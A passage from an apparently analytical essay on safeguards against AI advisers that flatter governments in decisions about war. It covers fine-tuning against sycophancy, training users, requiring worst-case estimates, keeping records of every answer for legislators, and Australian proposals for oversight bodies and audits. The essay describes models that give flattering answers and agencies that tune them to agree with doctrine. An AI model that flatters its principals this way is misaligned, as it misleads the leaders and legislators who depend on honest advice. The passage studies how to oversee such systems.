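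This is a theory, and the evidence on training is mixed. The West Point cadets accepted bad advice less often than the public did, perhaps because of their education, but they also changed their answers less often in general. When Chandra and colleagues warned simulated users about flattery, the users were still at some risk from it.

The two measures may also be less effective together than they seem, because the flattering answers that remain after fine-tuning are likely to be the subtle ones, which users find hardest to spot. If fine-tuning removed half of a model's flattering answers, and trained users would normally catch half of such answers, more than a quarter would probably still get through.

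An agency that wants its AI adviser to agree with it can undermine the design safeguards by telling the developer to count agreement with doctrine as accuracy. Training users is also a limited safeguard, because heads of government mostly don't take the courses that staff officers do.

### Judging advisers by their reasoning

Axelrod and Page want advisers judged on the depth and coherence of their advice instead of on outcomes. They also want formal procedures that make leaders consider the worst case, and a culture in which advisers are inclined to be honest. They concede that leaders find it hard not to reward advice that turned out well, according to the Ford School of Public Policy.

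The advice needs changing before it can apply to AI, because a human adviser who produces a deep, coherent argument has usually done some work, whereas a language model can write one for either side in seconds. A cabinet should instead check for things that fluent prose does not supply by itself: whether the adviser gave a probability for the worst outcome, whether it named evidence that would change its estimate, and whether anyone then looked for that evidence.

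If a worst case is required, its absence is easy to notice. In the earlier example of a gamble with a 20% chance of a ten-point loss, a cabinet that had to discuss the loss could no longer consider only the plan's probable success. A leader who wants the war can still read the worst case and accept the risk, or treat the requirement as a formality.

### A record that legislators can read

American intelligence analysts must state their main assumptions, present credible alternatives and explain why they rejected them. Gerber would extend the rule to war plans, requiring planners to show a red team's findings to the commander and write down their reasons for rejecting them. The same rule could cover AI, with a record of the question, the standing instructions, the list of files, the version of the model and every answer it gave. If an office outside the ministry kept this record, and a few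 legislators with security clearance could read it before a vote, an aide could no longer quietly discard four answers out of five.

Such a record might have shown Congress the dissents on Iraq that the Bush administration withheld in 2002. But legislators would also have had to ask about them, and none questioned the nuclear threat at that year's hearings.

Keeping a record of every answer could also discourage officials from asking the AI awkward questions, much as the agency heads Van Evera describes avoided studies that might leak. A fixed list of questions would help, because any left blank would be visible. It should cover at least the enemy's likely response, the reaction of other states and the cost of a long war. None of these safeguards binds a president who goes to war without asking Congress for a vote and plans it within a small circle, as happened before the attack on Iran.

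### The Australian recommendations

The fullest set of institutional proposals comes from an Australian National University project that Australia's defence department funded from 2022 to 2025. Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* collects the researchers' advice. The researchers have not tested their proposals, but several address weaknesses in the safeguards above.

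Mitja Sienknecht proposes an oversight body to advise on AI in decisions about force, with members from government, law, ethics, technology and civil society. It would sit inside the military organisation, with strong links to political and legal institutions. This would give it access to the systems but also expose it to the pressures that weakened earlier critics. Planners could more easily ignore a body that sat further away. Britain has tried a compromise since 2022, with an office for "net assessment and challenge" inside the defence ministry that also brings in outside critics.

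Yee-Kuang Heng recommends a similar challenge function for AI-assisted intelligence in Australia, and wants staff to practise questioning AI before a crisis begins. Jenny Davis would keep senior officers and intelligence specialists, not just technicians, at the centre of the decision. This would help if those experts disagreed with one another, but they may all share the state's expansionist beliefs, as Tirpitz, the leading naval expert in imperial Germany, did.

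Ashley Deeks wants contracts that let the defence department see a system's training data, training process and limitations. She also wants openness about reviews of AI errors. Sarah Logan's contribution suggests that getting such access will be difficult, because AI companies have little commercial reason to open their data to intelligence agencies. Erskine and Davis point out that even with full access, nobody can audit every step by which a machine-learning system reaches its output. A reviewer can still check the inputs, the outputs and who saw them, and most of the navy's tricks in the island example involved these.

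All these checks take time. Osonde Osoba, another of the researchers, describes a hypothetical case in which slow AI governance weakens deterrence because an opponent knows the state can't decide quickly. That worry is reasonable for a country under attack, but a government considering seizing an island can usually wait a few weeks. The rules could therefore make an exception for immediate self-defence. Advocates of expansion nearly always describe their war as self-defence, though, so the agency that wants the island should not decide whether there is an emergency.
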